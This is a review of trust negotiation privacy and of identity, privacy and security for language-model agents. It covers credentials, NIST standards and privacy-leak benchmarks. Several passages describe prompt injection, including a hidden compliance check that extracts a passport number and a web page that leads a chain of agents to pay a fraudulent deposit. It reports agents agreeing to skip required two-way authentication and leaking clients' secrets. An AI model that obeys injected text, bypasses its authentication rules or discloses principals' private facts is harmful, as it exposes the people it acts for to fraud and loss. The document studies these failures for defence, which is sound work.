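In an example from *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation*, Bob has a credential from the IRS, the US tax authority, certifying that he has a low income. He uses it to get a free living will from a charity, and his disclosure rule lets only registered nonprofit organisations see the credential. Alice has no such credential. Both visit SwampLand, an unfamiliar property site, which asks each of them, for no good reason, to prove a low income. Bob's agent replies with his disclosure rule, in case SwampLand is a nonprofit. Alice's agent has no credential and therefore no rule to send, so her negotiation fails. SwampLand can tell from the different responses that Bob has a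 low income, even though he hasn't shown his credential.

Neither agent has broken a rule. Earlier work called an exchange safe if the other party had met the disclosure rule for each credential before receiving it. "Safe" here means protected from an opponent, which the workshop definition calls security. Bob's agent sent no credentials, so the exchange counts as safe. SwampLand has no proof of Bob's income, but its guess is correct as long as his agent follows the protocol honestly.

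Bob's agent could lie about having the credential. *Protecting Sensitive Attributes in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough and Li, 2002) discusses a proposal by Seamons and colleagues that an agent with a sensitive credential should pretend not to have it until the other side happens to show enough to unlock it. But if the charity waits for a request before showing its registration, Bob never gets his will.

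### Acknowledgement rules

The leak occurs because an agent has disclosure rules only for credentials it holds. Winsborough and Li, in *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation*, add a second kind of rule, called an "ack policy" in the literature, which sets the condition the other party must meet before an agent reveals whether it has an attribute. The rule is attached to the attribute, so Alice can also have a rule for low income, whether or not she has one.

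Suppose Alice and Bob will discuss their income only with registered nonprofits. When SwampLand asks about it, both agents request proof that SwampLand is a registered nonprofit. SwampLand learns that Alice and Bob consider their income private, but nothing about how much they earn.

The 2002 paper sums up the approach as "Discuss sensitive topics only with appropriate opponents." Even a healthy person should therefore ask for proof before answering questions about his health. If he answers freely for years and then starts asking for proof, the change suggests that he has fallen ill.

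Disclosure rules are still useful because someone with a copy of a credential can use it to prove to others what they would otherwise only know. In another of Winsborough and Li's examples, a charity's purchasing agent acknowledges her job to the charity's business partners, but sends the credential itself only to companies with certified security practices. A disclosure rule is also enough when only an attribute's value is sensitive. For example, everyone has a blood type, so refusing to show a blood-type credential reveals nothing.

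### Two agents that an opponent can't tell apart

To prove that a strategy closes the leak, Winsborough and Li needed a definition that covers everything an opponent can observe. Let E be the set of credentials an agent holds and T(e) the set of attributes that credential e proves. For an opponent M, let U be the set of attributes whose acknowledgement rules M doesn't meet. The agent may release to M only the credentials that prove nothing in U:

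R(E, U) = {e ∈ E : T(e) ∩ U = ∅}

Now compare two versions of the agent with the same key and the same rules, but with different credentials E and E′. A strategy is safe if, for every opponent M,

R(E, U) = R(E′, U) implies that both versions give M the same replies

whatever messages M sends. M may be several parties who pool what they learn, in which case U contains the attributes whose rules none of them meets. M can't forge credentials. For strategies that make random choices, the replies may differ, but no efficient test may tell the two versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

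SwampLand isn't a nonprofit, so U contains low income. Bob has one credential and Alice has none, but neither can release anything to SwampLand. A safe strategy must therefore make their agents behave identically if their rules are the same. A strategy that replies with disclosure rules violates this requirement in its first message.

The eager strategy passes when it uses acknowledgement rules to decide what to send, because it then sends only credentials in R(E, U). Two versions of an agent with the same releasable credentials therefore send the same first message and, as long as they receive the same replies, the same later messages. When a credential doesn't arrive, the opponent can't tell whether the agent lacks it or is withholding it.

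### Asking specific questions safely

Unlike the eager strategy, the trust-target-graph protocol lets agents ask for only the credentials they need. The two sides build a shared graph in which each node is a request for proof of an attribute. An agent asked about a sensitive attribute adds a counter-request based on its acknowledgement rule, whether or not it has the attribute. Until the other side meets that counter-request, the agent does nothing that depends on whether it has the attribute.

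Credentials that delegate authority make this harder. Suppose Alice tells only members of the Better Business Bureau, a US business association, that she is a student at State University. The university lets a campus registrar certify its students. If a stranger asks whether the registrar has certified her and she says yes, he can infer that she is a student. Her agent must therefore protect the registrar's certification at least as strictly as her student status.

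Inference also works from the general to the specific. A stranger who learns that Alice isn't a student can infer that the registrar hasn't certified her as one. If the registrar's statement is sensitive, her agent mustn't reveal whether she is a student until the stranger has also met the rule that protects that statement.

With these precautions, a web publisher that offers a student discount can negotiate with Alice as follows:

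1. The publisher asks her to prove that she is a student at State University.
2. Alice asks for proof of membership in the Better Business Bureau.
3. The publisher shows its membership credential.
4. Alice shows the university's delegation to the registrar and the registrar's credential for her.

If Alice weren't a student, the first three messages would be the same. Only the fourth would differ, and by then the publisher is entitled to know whether she is a student.

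The agent has to collect delegation credentials before it negotiates. If it looked them up only when it met an unfamiliar attribute, an opponent who could see its network traffic might conclude that it didn't have that attribute. The order in which it handles requests must not depend on its secrets. Winsborough and Li prove that every strategy in the family they build on this protocol meets their definition. An opponent can still ignore the protocol and make the negotiation fail.

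### Why weaker definitions fail

A negotiation strategy can prevent an opponent from learning whether an agent has any particular attribute, yet still let him work out that she holds either a CIA credential or an NSA credential. That could put her in danger, even though he doesn't know which intelligence agency employs her.

A stricter alternative requires that the opponent be unable to rule out any combination of hidden attributes. This prevents the inference about the two agencies, but it ignores probability. Suppose two different certificates prove a low income, and 20% of people hold the common one, 1% hold the rare one and 79% hold neither. If Alice's replies rule out the common certificate but not the rare one, she could still have a low income, but the opponent's estimate of that probability falls from 21% to about 1% (1/80). The definition based on indistinguishable replies doesn't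 allow this, because it hides which credentials she holds as well as which attributes they prove.

Even that definition leaves gaps. Suppose most people with a subsidised travel card have low incomes. If Bob's agent shows the card freely, SwampLand can infer that Bob probably has a low income. Winsborough and Li suggest treating such a card as if it also proved a low income, which would protect Bob but prevent him from showing the card to most strangers. One person's answers can also reveal something about another, such as a spouse with the same household income.

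### The choice of rule as a clue

The formal definition compares two versions of an agent with the same acknowledgement rules, so it doesn't cover what an opponent can learn from someone's choice to use a rule. Yu and Winslett raised this objection in *Policy migration for sensitive credentials in trust negotiation* (2003), according to Winsborough and Li. People with nothing to hide won't bother with a rule, so those who use one will attract suspicion.

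Suppose 10% of a site's visitors have a low income, and that 90% of them use an acknowledgement rule for it, compared with 30% of everyone else. Of 1,000 visitors, 90 with a low income and 270 without one use the rule. When the site meets the rule, its estimate rises from 10% to

90 / (90 + 270) = 25%

This is a much smaller leak than the one that exposed Bob, but a lender or landlord might still act on it.

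Winsborough and Li reply that using a rule should take less effort than not using one. Whoever defines an attribute would also publish a recommended acknowledgement rule for it. The attribute's name would include a reference, such as a web address, to the document with the definition and the rule. An agent asked about low income would fetch the rule and apply it automatically. If everyone did so, the site's estimate would stay at 10%. Even if just 80% of the people without a low income used the rule, it would rise only to 90/810, or 11%.

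The reply is convincing for people who are satisfied with the recommended rule. But someone who wants a stricter rule has to choose between weaker protection and standing out.

Yu and Winslett's own remedy, policy migration, moves the condition to a different credential. Suppose SwampLand asks Bob for proof of his income and his address. His agent asks for proof of nonprofit status before it shows his address, so SwampLand can no longer link the condition to his income. Winsborough and Li object that SwampLand can return later and ask only for the address. If Bob's agent then shows it without any condition, SwampLand can infer that he has the income credential. Moving conditions can also make a negotiation fail when it could have succeeded.

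*Preventing attribute information leakage in automated trust negotiation* (Irwin and Yu, 2005) judges safety by how much information an opponent gains rather than by the messages the agents exchange. It proposes policy databases to prevent unauthorised inferences, and reports that they protect as well as existing solutions without limiting people's freedom to set their own rules.

A shared collection of rules could achieve this if people without an attribute took their rules from it in the same proportions as people with the attribute. Suppose 70% of people with a low income would discuss it only with nonprofits, and 30% only with government offices. If everyone else draws one of these rules at random with the same odds, a visitor who asks for proof of nonprofit status has a low income with probability

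(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 10%

The site gains no information, even though its visitors use different rules. But this holds only if people with nothing to hide also take part. Otherwise, the site's estimate rises as it did before.

### Proving a statement without showing the document

So far, an agent that wants to prove an attribute has had to send the whole credential. A driving licence that proves its holder is over 21 also reveals her address and exact date of birth. Li and colleagues describe credentials that separate these facts, and a protocol that combines these credentials with acknowledgement rules.

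In such a credential, the issuer signs a commitment, a number that fixes a value without revealing it. A common form is

C = gˣhʳ

where x is the value, r is a random number that only the holder knows, and g and h are public. All calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number. Because r is random, C gives no clue to x. To claim a different value later, the holder would have to solve a problem for which there is no publicly known practical method on ordinary computers.

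A zero-knowledge proof convinces the other party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alice can prove that she knows the numbers behind C:

1. She chooses random numbers a and b and sends t = gᵃhᵇ.
2. The other party sends a random number c.
3. She sends u = a + cx and v = b + cr.
4. The other party checks that gᵘhᵛ = tCᶜ.

The random values a and b hide x and r in her reply. Someone who didn't know x and r could pass the check only by guessing c before sending t.

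To prove that she turns 21 by the end of 2026, Alice must show that 2005 − x isn't negative, where x is her year of birth. One method is to commit separately to the number's seven binary digits, then use similar proofs to show that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. If she was born in 1990, the number is 15 and its digits are 0001111, but if she was born in 2010, the number is −5 and no seven digits will work.

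A record of the four steps above wouldn't convince anyone else, because a forger could choose c, u and v first and then calculate a t that fits. Li and colleagues call this a non-repeatable proof, unlike a copy of a credential, which is repeatable because the recipient can show it to others. In their system, acknowledgement rules control hints and non-repeatable proofs, while disclosure rules control repeatable proofs.

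### Opening a deadlock

Cryptography can also break some of the cycles that stop honest negotiators, such as the deadlock over the paint manufacturer's credit rating and the supplier's quality certificate.

With an oblivious envelope, the supplier can encrypt its certificate so that only someone with the issuer's signature on a suitable credit rating can read it. The supplier doesn't learn whether the buyer has opened the envelope. If the buyer has the rating, the supplier's condition is met and the buyer can read the certificate. The buyer then finds its own condition met and sends the rating.

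If the supplier also wants to hide whether it has a certificate, it must send an envelope either way. Li and colleagues propose that a negotiator without the certificate put a random string inside, so that someone who can't open the envelope can't tell which it contains.

Some cycles remain. Li and colleagues describe two CIA agents, Alice and Bob, who acknowledge their employment only to CIA agents of level 2 or above, and reveal their level only to holders of an FBI credential. Both have all the necessary credentials, but Bob doesn't know to put his FBI credential in the envelope unless Alice shows him her rule about levels, and that rule would suggest that she works for the CIA.

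### What cryptography leaves exposed

Cryptography can hide the rule as well as the credential. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bank offers a loan to anyone with a credit score above 680 and an income above $55,000, or a score above 700 and an income above $45,000. The bank considers these thresholds a trade secret, and the customer, Carol, doesn't want to reveal her figures. They run a joint calculation on her certified values and the bank's secret rule, and both learn only whether she qualifies.

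Repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals little. If the bank could rerun the calculation with different thresholds, it could halve the range of Carol's possible income each time. Seven answers would narrow an income between $0 and $128,000 to a $1,000 range, and Carol wouldn't see that the thresholds had changed. Her agent should therefore limit how many answers it gives.

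Cryptographic proofs don't remove the need for acknowledgement rules either. If Bob's agent offered SwampLand a zero-knowledge proof of low income and Alice's agent refused, SwampLand would learn as much as before. *Trust Negotiation with Hidden Credentials, Hidden Policies, and Policy Cycles* (Frikken, Li and Atallah, 2006) presents a scheme that addresses all three together, but Li and colleagues note that it works with only one type of credential.

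Anonymity is a separate problem. *Anonymity Preserving Techniques in Trust Negotiations* (Ray, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) considers negotiators who want to prove their attributes without revealing who they are. Suppose Alice proves that she lives in a town of 5,000 people, was born in 1990 and is a nurse. If one resident in 60 was born that year and one in 100 of any age group is a nurse, the expected number of other residents who fit is 4,999 / (60 × 100), or about 0.8. The chance that she is the only one is about 43%, even if every proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves. Her network address may also identify her, so some of the paper's techniques are useful only over an anonymous connection.

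## Credentials and private information in the hands of language-model agents

Trust negotiation assumes that each side runs a program that follows its strategy exactly. In a language-model agent, by contrast, a large language model makes the decisions and calls other programs, known as tools, to carry them out. The agent can present credentials to a supplier and also discuss the purchase in ordinary English. Code can enforce a disclosure rule for each credential, but usually nothing checks a sentence such as "we could go up to 50,000 euros".

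### From issue to presentation

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has two that agents can use to identify themselves. A decentralised identifier is a name that an agent creates for itself, and it leads to a public document containing the agent's public keys. A verifiable credential is a standard format for a signed statement about whoever controls such an identifier. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, combine the two. For the paint manufacturer's buying agent, the process could run like this:

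1. The buying agent generates a private key and a public key. It records its identifier and public key in a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations maintain jointly so that none can secretly change it.
2. The manufacturer signs a credential stating that the agent with this identifier may buy solvent on its behalf.
3. The agent stores the credential in its digital wallet.
4. When a supplier asks for proof, the agent wraps the credential in a "presentation" and signs that with its own private key.
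5. The supplier looks up both parties' public keys. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the presentation.
6. The supplier decides whether it trusts the manufacturer to make this statement.

The credentials in earlier trust negotiations contained the holder's public key. A verifiable credential can instead contain only the holder's identifier, so an agent can replace a compromised key by updating its own entry in the ledger, without asking the manufacturer for a new credential. The ledger doesn't show which issuers are trustworthy, however. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who decides that, and suggest adapting the European Union's lists of trusted issuers, which now serve people and companies.

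### A language model in charge of the exchange

At the Technical University of Berlin, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a prototype with two organisations of two agents each. A new agent started with a basic credential that identified it only as an agent. It used this to get a fuller credential from an issuing agent in its own organisation, then presented that credential to an agent in the other organisation. Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, while the language model decided what to send and what to do next, following a procedure described in its instructions.

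The tests used OpenAI models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 100 runs per model inside each organisation and 10 between the two. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded between the organisations and inside one of them. Inside the other, it usually failed despite almost identical instructions, partly because the agents there accessed their tools differently. Some agents asked again for data they already had, and some waited forever after the two sides had authenticated each other. Several altered a credential while passing it on, for example by misspelling an attribute, so the signature no longer matched.

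These failures stopped honest agents from finishing their tasks, but they didn't let an impostor in, because a damaged credential fails the check. In a more serious run, one agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to issue a credential, even though their instructions required it in both directions.

One such lapse in several hundred runs would be a minor fault if it happened only by chance, but an opponent can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an opponent who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting a credential. The opponent can also argue for an exception, which nobody did in Berlin. Newer models would probably copy credentials more accurately, but they might still accept some arguments for skipping a check.

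Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues therefore plan to let fixed code pass credentials between the agents and the tools. This should also save time, since the ledger and the cryptography took less than 1% of the total time and the models took most of the rest. The model would still start dialogues, interpret plain-language statements and decide whether to share a credential. Trust negotiation uses explicit rules for that last decision. A safer design would have the code enforce each credential's disclosure rule and let the model choose only among credentials whose rules the other side has satisfied.

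### What a valid credential leaves open

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources and identifies five gaps in the technology and standards for identifying agents. The most basic concerns intent. Existing methods can confirm which program is connected, but not what it is about to do. If a supplier hides an instruction in its catalogue, a manufacturer's buying agent may follow it as if it came from the manufacturer. The agent's credentials remain valid throughout this attack, which is called prompt injection. One proposal adds a fingerprint of the model and its software to the public document for the agent's identifier, so that modifying either invalidates the agent's identity. The fingerprint would still match after a prompt injection, because the injected instruction changes neither the model nor its software.

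Another gap is proving authority that has been delegated through several agents. Suppose the manufacturer authorises its buying agent to spend 50,000 euros. The buying agent hires a freight agent for 2,000, and the freight agent hires a customs agent for 300. Each step should grant less authority than the one before, and the customs office should be able to trace the authority back to the manufacturer. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, works well for a single step, and with an extension its tokens can name both the principal and the agent. But Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in production that proves a whole chain.

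Agents are also easy to copy. Somebody who copies an agent along with its key can run hundreds of instances under one identity, for example to inflate a supplier's ratings. Special hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, which makes copying harder but not impossible.

Gaps remain in oversight, computing demands and privacy. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations could fully see how their agents communicated with one another. Stricter rules may reduce this visibility if employees respond by running unapproved agents outside the company's logs. Checking credentials at every step takes computing power, and each check leaves a record of who asked whom for proof and when. Zero-knowledge proofs hide a credential's contents but not this record.

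Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity systems designed from first principles. The difficulty of proving an agent's intent is weak support for this, since a passport doesn't prove what its holder will do either. Delegation is a stronger reason, because a purchase can pass through three companies' agents in seconds and someone has to be accountable for it.

### The American standards project

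In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their access, link their actions to a person's authorisation and reduce the damage from prompt injection. NIST assumed that existing standards can meet much of this need. It plans to test standards such as OAuth with commercially available products and publish a practical guide.

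The initial project covers agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control more. It leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", so it doesn't cover a buying agent that deals with an unfamiliar supplier.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed it with two blog posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* in August 2026 and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets in the October post. Under these tenets, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. A record that the agent can't alter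 should show what it did.

The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. With this separation, the two Berlin agents could still have agreed to skip a check, but their agreement would have had no effect.

The tenets cover both consumers' and companies' agents, and NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet all of them. That brings NIST closer to Otsuka and colleagues' view. The demonstrations and the guide are still to come. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026.

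### Norms for free conversation

An agent that has proved its identity can still disclose information it shouldn't. Researchers usually judge what an agent should disclose by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can appropriately share with a doctor but not with a loan officer. The information is the same in both cases, so a list of forbidden words can't distinguish them.

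A disclosure rule can express a norm like this, but somebody has to write it in advance for each kind of information. A language model can judge cases that no rule covers, but it can also judge wrongly. To count its mistakes, researchers first need to know the right judgement in each case.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model label facts from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned, then weighted and combined the answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same three viewpoints for their benchmark, AgentCIScope, but protected a fact only when all three agreed. They also checked each case against a privacy law or regulation. Their benchmark should therefore contain fewer debatable violations.

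### Leaks in ordinary office work

AgentCIScope, published in October 2026, tests agents on 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a confidential background check among the files and includes details from it in the message, although nobody asked for them and the task doesn't require them.

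Guo and colleagues tested eight models in four frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows each model's results in the framework where it leaked least. A leak means at least one protected fact reached somebody who shouldn't have received it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Leaks in one run | Leaks in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
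| GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates come from a stress test. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a summary that a reader could understand without other documents. They kept only the tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked information. The agents received no privacy instructions. They would probably leak less often in everyday use, but the models can still be usefully compared because they all did the same tasks.

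Claude Opus 5 leaked information repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If it had leaked independently with a probability of 32.5% in every run, it would have leaked at least once in five runs on 86% of tasks, but it did so on only 46%. The agents were better at protecting facts that look sensitive in any setting than facts that are sensitive only in context. Averaged over all the agents, 17.1% of credit card details leaked, compared with 84.7% of protected personal preferences.

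*Loose Lips*, also from October 2026, studies conversations in which one agent contacts another for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. Each agent has a file of personal facts about its own user, 147 on average. Sharma and colleagues ran 4,410 combinations of users and purposes with small and medium-sized models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured the proportion of inappropriate facts and the proportion of necessary facts that the first agent revealed.

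In conversations of six turns, Llama 3.1 8B revealed 0.9% of the inappropriate facts and 25.7% of the necessary ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B revealed 4.0% and 40.5%, respectively. The rates for inappropriate facts are much lower than AgentCIScope's leakage rates, but they count facts instead of tasks. If 100 facts in a file are inappropriate, a rate of 4% means four leaks in one conversation.

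Longer conversations can give an agent more chances to leak, but the effect varies by model. When Sharma and colleagues extended the conversation from one turn to six, the leak rate rose from 1.6% to 4.9% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B but stayed at 2.4% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage is linked to the ability to do the task and may be a structural feature of such agents. AgentCIScope is evidence against a link that strong, because Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed almost the same share of its tasks, but Kimi K3 leaked nearly three times as often. However, Guo and colleagues designed those tasks so that an agent could complete them without any protected fact, whereas in a negotiation a secret may be useful to both sides.

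### Secrets that matter to the deal

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations in which the agents' secrets affect the outcome. Between three and seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal, such as a plan to connect at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy to the grid. Every scenario has a solution that would satisfy everyone if all the facts were known, so an agent that keeps its secrets makes an agreement harder to find.

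When the agents had to work out which facts were private, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 35.7%, Llama 4 Maverick 39.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.0% and GPT-4 61.4%. Most of these leaks were hints. In one negotiation, an official revealed that a large new project made the deal urgent. Despite these leaks, the agents rarely reached agreement. GPT-4 did so most often, in 13.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

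Juneja and colleagues call these negotiations non-adversarial because no agent sets out to attack another. But the agents have conflicting preferences and can exploit what they learn, like the honest supplier who wants to know the buyer's price limit. The results therefore mix facts that an agent volunteered with facts that another agent drew out of it.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) separates the two with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. An agent negotiates for a person over matters such as a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The person sets a limit, the worst terms the agent may accept. The agent faces the same situation seven times, once with a cooperative counterpart and six times with one that uses a different tactic each time. The change from the cooperative version measures each tactic's effect.

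A fixed program plays the other side and exploits every mistake. Suppose the paint manufacturer will pay at most 50,000 euros for its solvent, and a careful agent could get it for 40,000. A price of 43,000 secures 70% of the possible saving. If the agent reveals the limit, the program demands 50,000 and never lowers the price, so the manufacturer saves nothing. Liu tested this with a simple rule-based negotiator, which secured 70% of the possible gain on average. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced the gain to zero. Real opponents are often less ruthless, and Liu notes that current language models frequently fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

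Liu tested 17 models with public weights, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without accepting terms beyond the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, with Gemma 4 26B scoring highest. The rule-based negotiator succeeded 92% of the time. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning and didn't test the leading commercial models.

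On average, the models stated the limit in about a third of negotiations, though the rate for individual models ranged from 2% to 80%. The tactics hardly changed the rate.

| The other side's tactic | Negotiations in which the agent stated its limit | Negotiations with any breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a secret under a pretext | +1 point | +4 points |
| Sets a false deadline | −1 | +1 |
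| Invents a law or policy | −2 | 0 |
| Hides an instruction in its message | +3 | +16 |
| Starts with a very low offer | +3 | +6 |
| Refuses to move | +3 | +3 |

Agents that disclosed a client's limit mostly did so through carelessness. In one negotiation over an internet bill, a company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The company had not asked for the client's limit, and the deal closed at $145.

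Hidden instructions, by contrast, led agents to reveal information they would otherwise have kept private. One message contained a supposed automated compliance check that required a passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Agents followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, depending on the model.

Across all the models, breaches were only four percentage points more common when the other side used a pretext to ask for a secret than when it was cooperative, since many agents would have revealed something anyway. Without this comparison, the pretext would seem more effective than it was, because one model gave up the secret in 56% of the cases with a pretext and another in 49%.

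### Instructions and training

The easiest remedy is to tell an agent what to keep private. In Juneja and colleagues' negotiations, instructions that named the private facts and the penalties for revealing them reduced leakage from 35.1% to 25.0% for GPT-5, but only from 35.7% to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. The instructions also lowered the rate of agreement, from 13.5% to 9.2% for GPT-4 and from 7.9% to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

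Sharma and colleagues instructed their agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything. They report that this cut leakage by about 61% on average without reducing the share of necessary facts that the agents passed on. The effect varied widely among the three models they examined most closely. In six-turn conversations, leakage fell by 43% in one and 16% in another, and rose slightly in the third. An instruction to complete the task at all costs raised average leakage by 39%, even though it also told the agents not to share private information.

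Instructions can make an agent so cautious that it becomes less useful. Liu gave Qwen3.5 9B instructions from an earlier benchmark for loyal agents. The model committed fewer breaches, but it closed deals in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%, and its overall success rate fell by 7 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to protect their principals instead. During training, the model writes several replies to a probing question from the other side. A second model plays the opponent. It sees the conversation but not the principal's file, and tries to work out the private facts. A judge then compares its guesses with the file. The leakage score is

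L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is how much of secret i the opponent recovered, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how damaging the secret is. The reward for the reply is U − 0.5L, where U measures from 0 to 1 how far the reply advances the principal's task. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

This reward discourages flat refusals, which score zero because they don't advance the task. But it can also give a serious leak a higher score than a discreet reply. Suppose the buying agent's secrets are its price limit, with weight 3, and its deadline, with weight 1. A fully useful reply that reveals the limit scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, while a discreet reply that makes only a little progress scores 0.33. The judge is supposed to lower U when a reply weakens the principal's position, which reduces this risk if the judge detects the problem.

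Huang and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones, with and without a prompt about loyalty.

| Model | Leakage: no prompt | Leakage: loyalty prompt | Leakage: after training | Usefulness: no prompt | Usefulness: loyalty prompt | Usefulness: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 61.7% | 62.8% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 62.5% |
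| Qwen3 4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | Not trained | 65.0% | 66.2% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | Not trained | 65.8% | 66.2% | Not trained |

Training reduced leakage far more than the prompt did, and the replies became more useful. Human reviewers confirmed false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training, so the models didn't achieve this by lying more. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B kept more than 80% of their improvement when Huang and colleagues replaced the opponent with a model they hadn't used in training.

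However, the opponent used the same approach throughout training, whereas a real supplier could look for questions that still work. Huang and colleagues also measured leakage one reply at a time, which could miss small hints that add up over a long negotiation.

Every test put the agent against an opponent who was probing for information. Because no test used a cooperative partner for comparison, the results don't show how many leaks came from the agent's carelessness and how many the opponent extracted. The mistakes that remained after training suggest that carelessness was still part of the problem. In a typical one, the agent supported a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

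### Filters between agents

A filter checks an agent's messages before the other side sees them. Liu tested a related safeguard, code that blocks an agreement unless the agent has the authority to make it. This stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because the code doesn't check messages. Liu concludes that protecting secrets would require a filter on message content, but doesn't test one. We therefore don't know how much a filter would reduce leakage in these negotiations or how many deals it would prevent.

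A simple filter could block any message that contains the number 50,000. It would catch many careless statements of the limit, but it would also block a legitimate offer at that price. Liu's method for detecting disclosures is more precise because it looks for the number and a phrase such as "the most we can pay" in the same sentence. Neither method would catch "five times what we paid last spring". A second language model could recognise such a paraphrase, but it could also make mistakes, because it would have to read messages that an opponent may have influenced.

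Another approach is to keep the secret from the language model. AirGapAgent, a design from 2024, restricts which information reaches the model. For the buying agent, ordinary code could store the limit of 50,000 euros while the model sees only a target price. The code would check each offer before the model could accept it. The model could then not reveal the limit, either by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, although it might bargain less well without that information.

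A supplier could still learn about the limit from which offers the agent accepts, much as a bank could narrow down a customer's income with repeated yes-or-no questions. Binding offers make this expensive, because a supplier that offers the solvent at 45,000 euros as a test has to sell at that price if the agent accepts.

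## Harm that passes from one language-model agent to another

Companies often divide a job among several language-model agents, which send one another summaries, plans and requests. The group can fail even if each agent passes its tests individually, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review revised in April 2026, describes a simple case with no attacker. GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which might have seemed acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. Newer models probably lose less each time, but the losses still compound.

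Messages can also carry instructions. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text and can mistake one for the other. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". If a web page misleads one agent, that agent may write a message that misleads the next.

### From a web page to a payment

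Suppose the paint manufacturer replaces its buying agent with three agents. One reads suppliers' websites, one plans purchases, and one can pay from the company's account. A fraudster puts a message on a website telling any AI agent that reads it that buyers must pay a deposit in advance.

1. The research agent includes the deposit in its summary as a normal requirement.
2. The planning agent trusts the summary and adds the deposit to the plan.
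3. The payment agent takes its orders from the planning agent and sends the money.

Each agent acts within its permissions. The website has no authority over the company's money, but its text has reached an agent that can spend it. The payment order does not show that the demand came from outside. An honest supplier's page with an outdated account number could misdirect a payment in the same way, though that would be a safety threat rather than a security threat.

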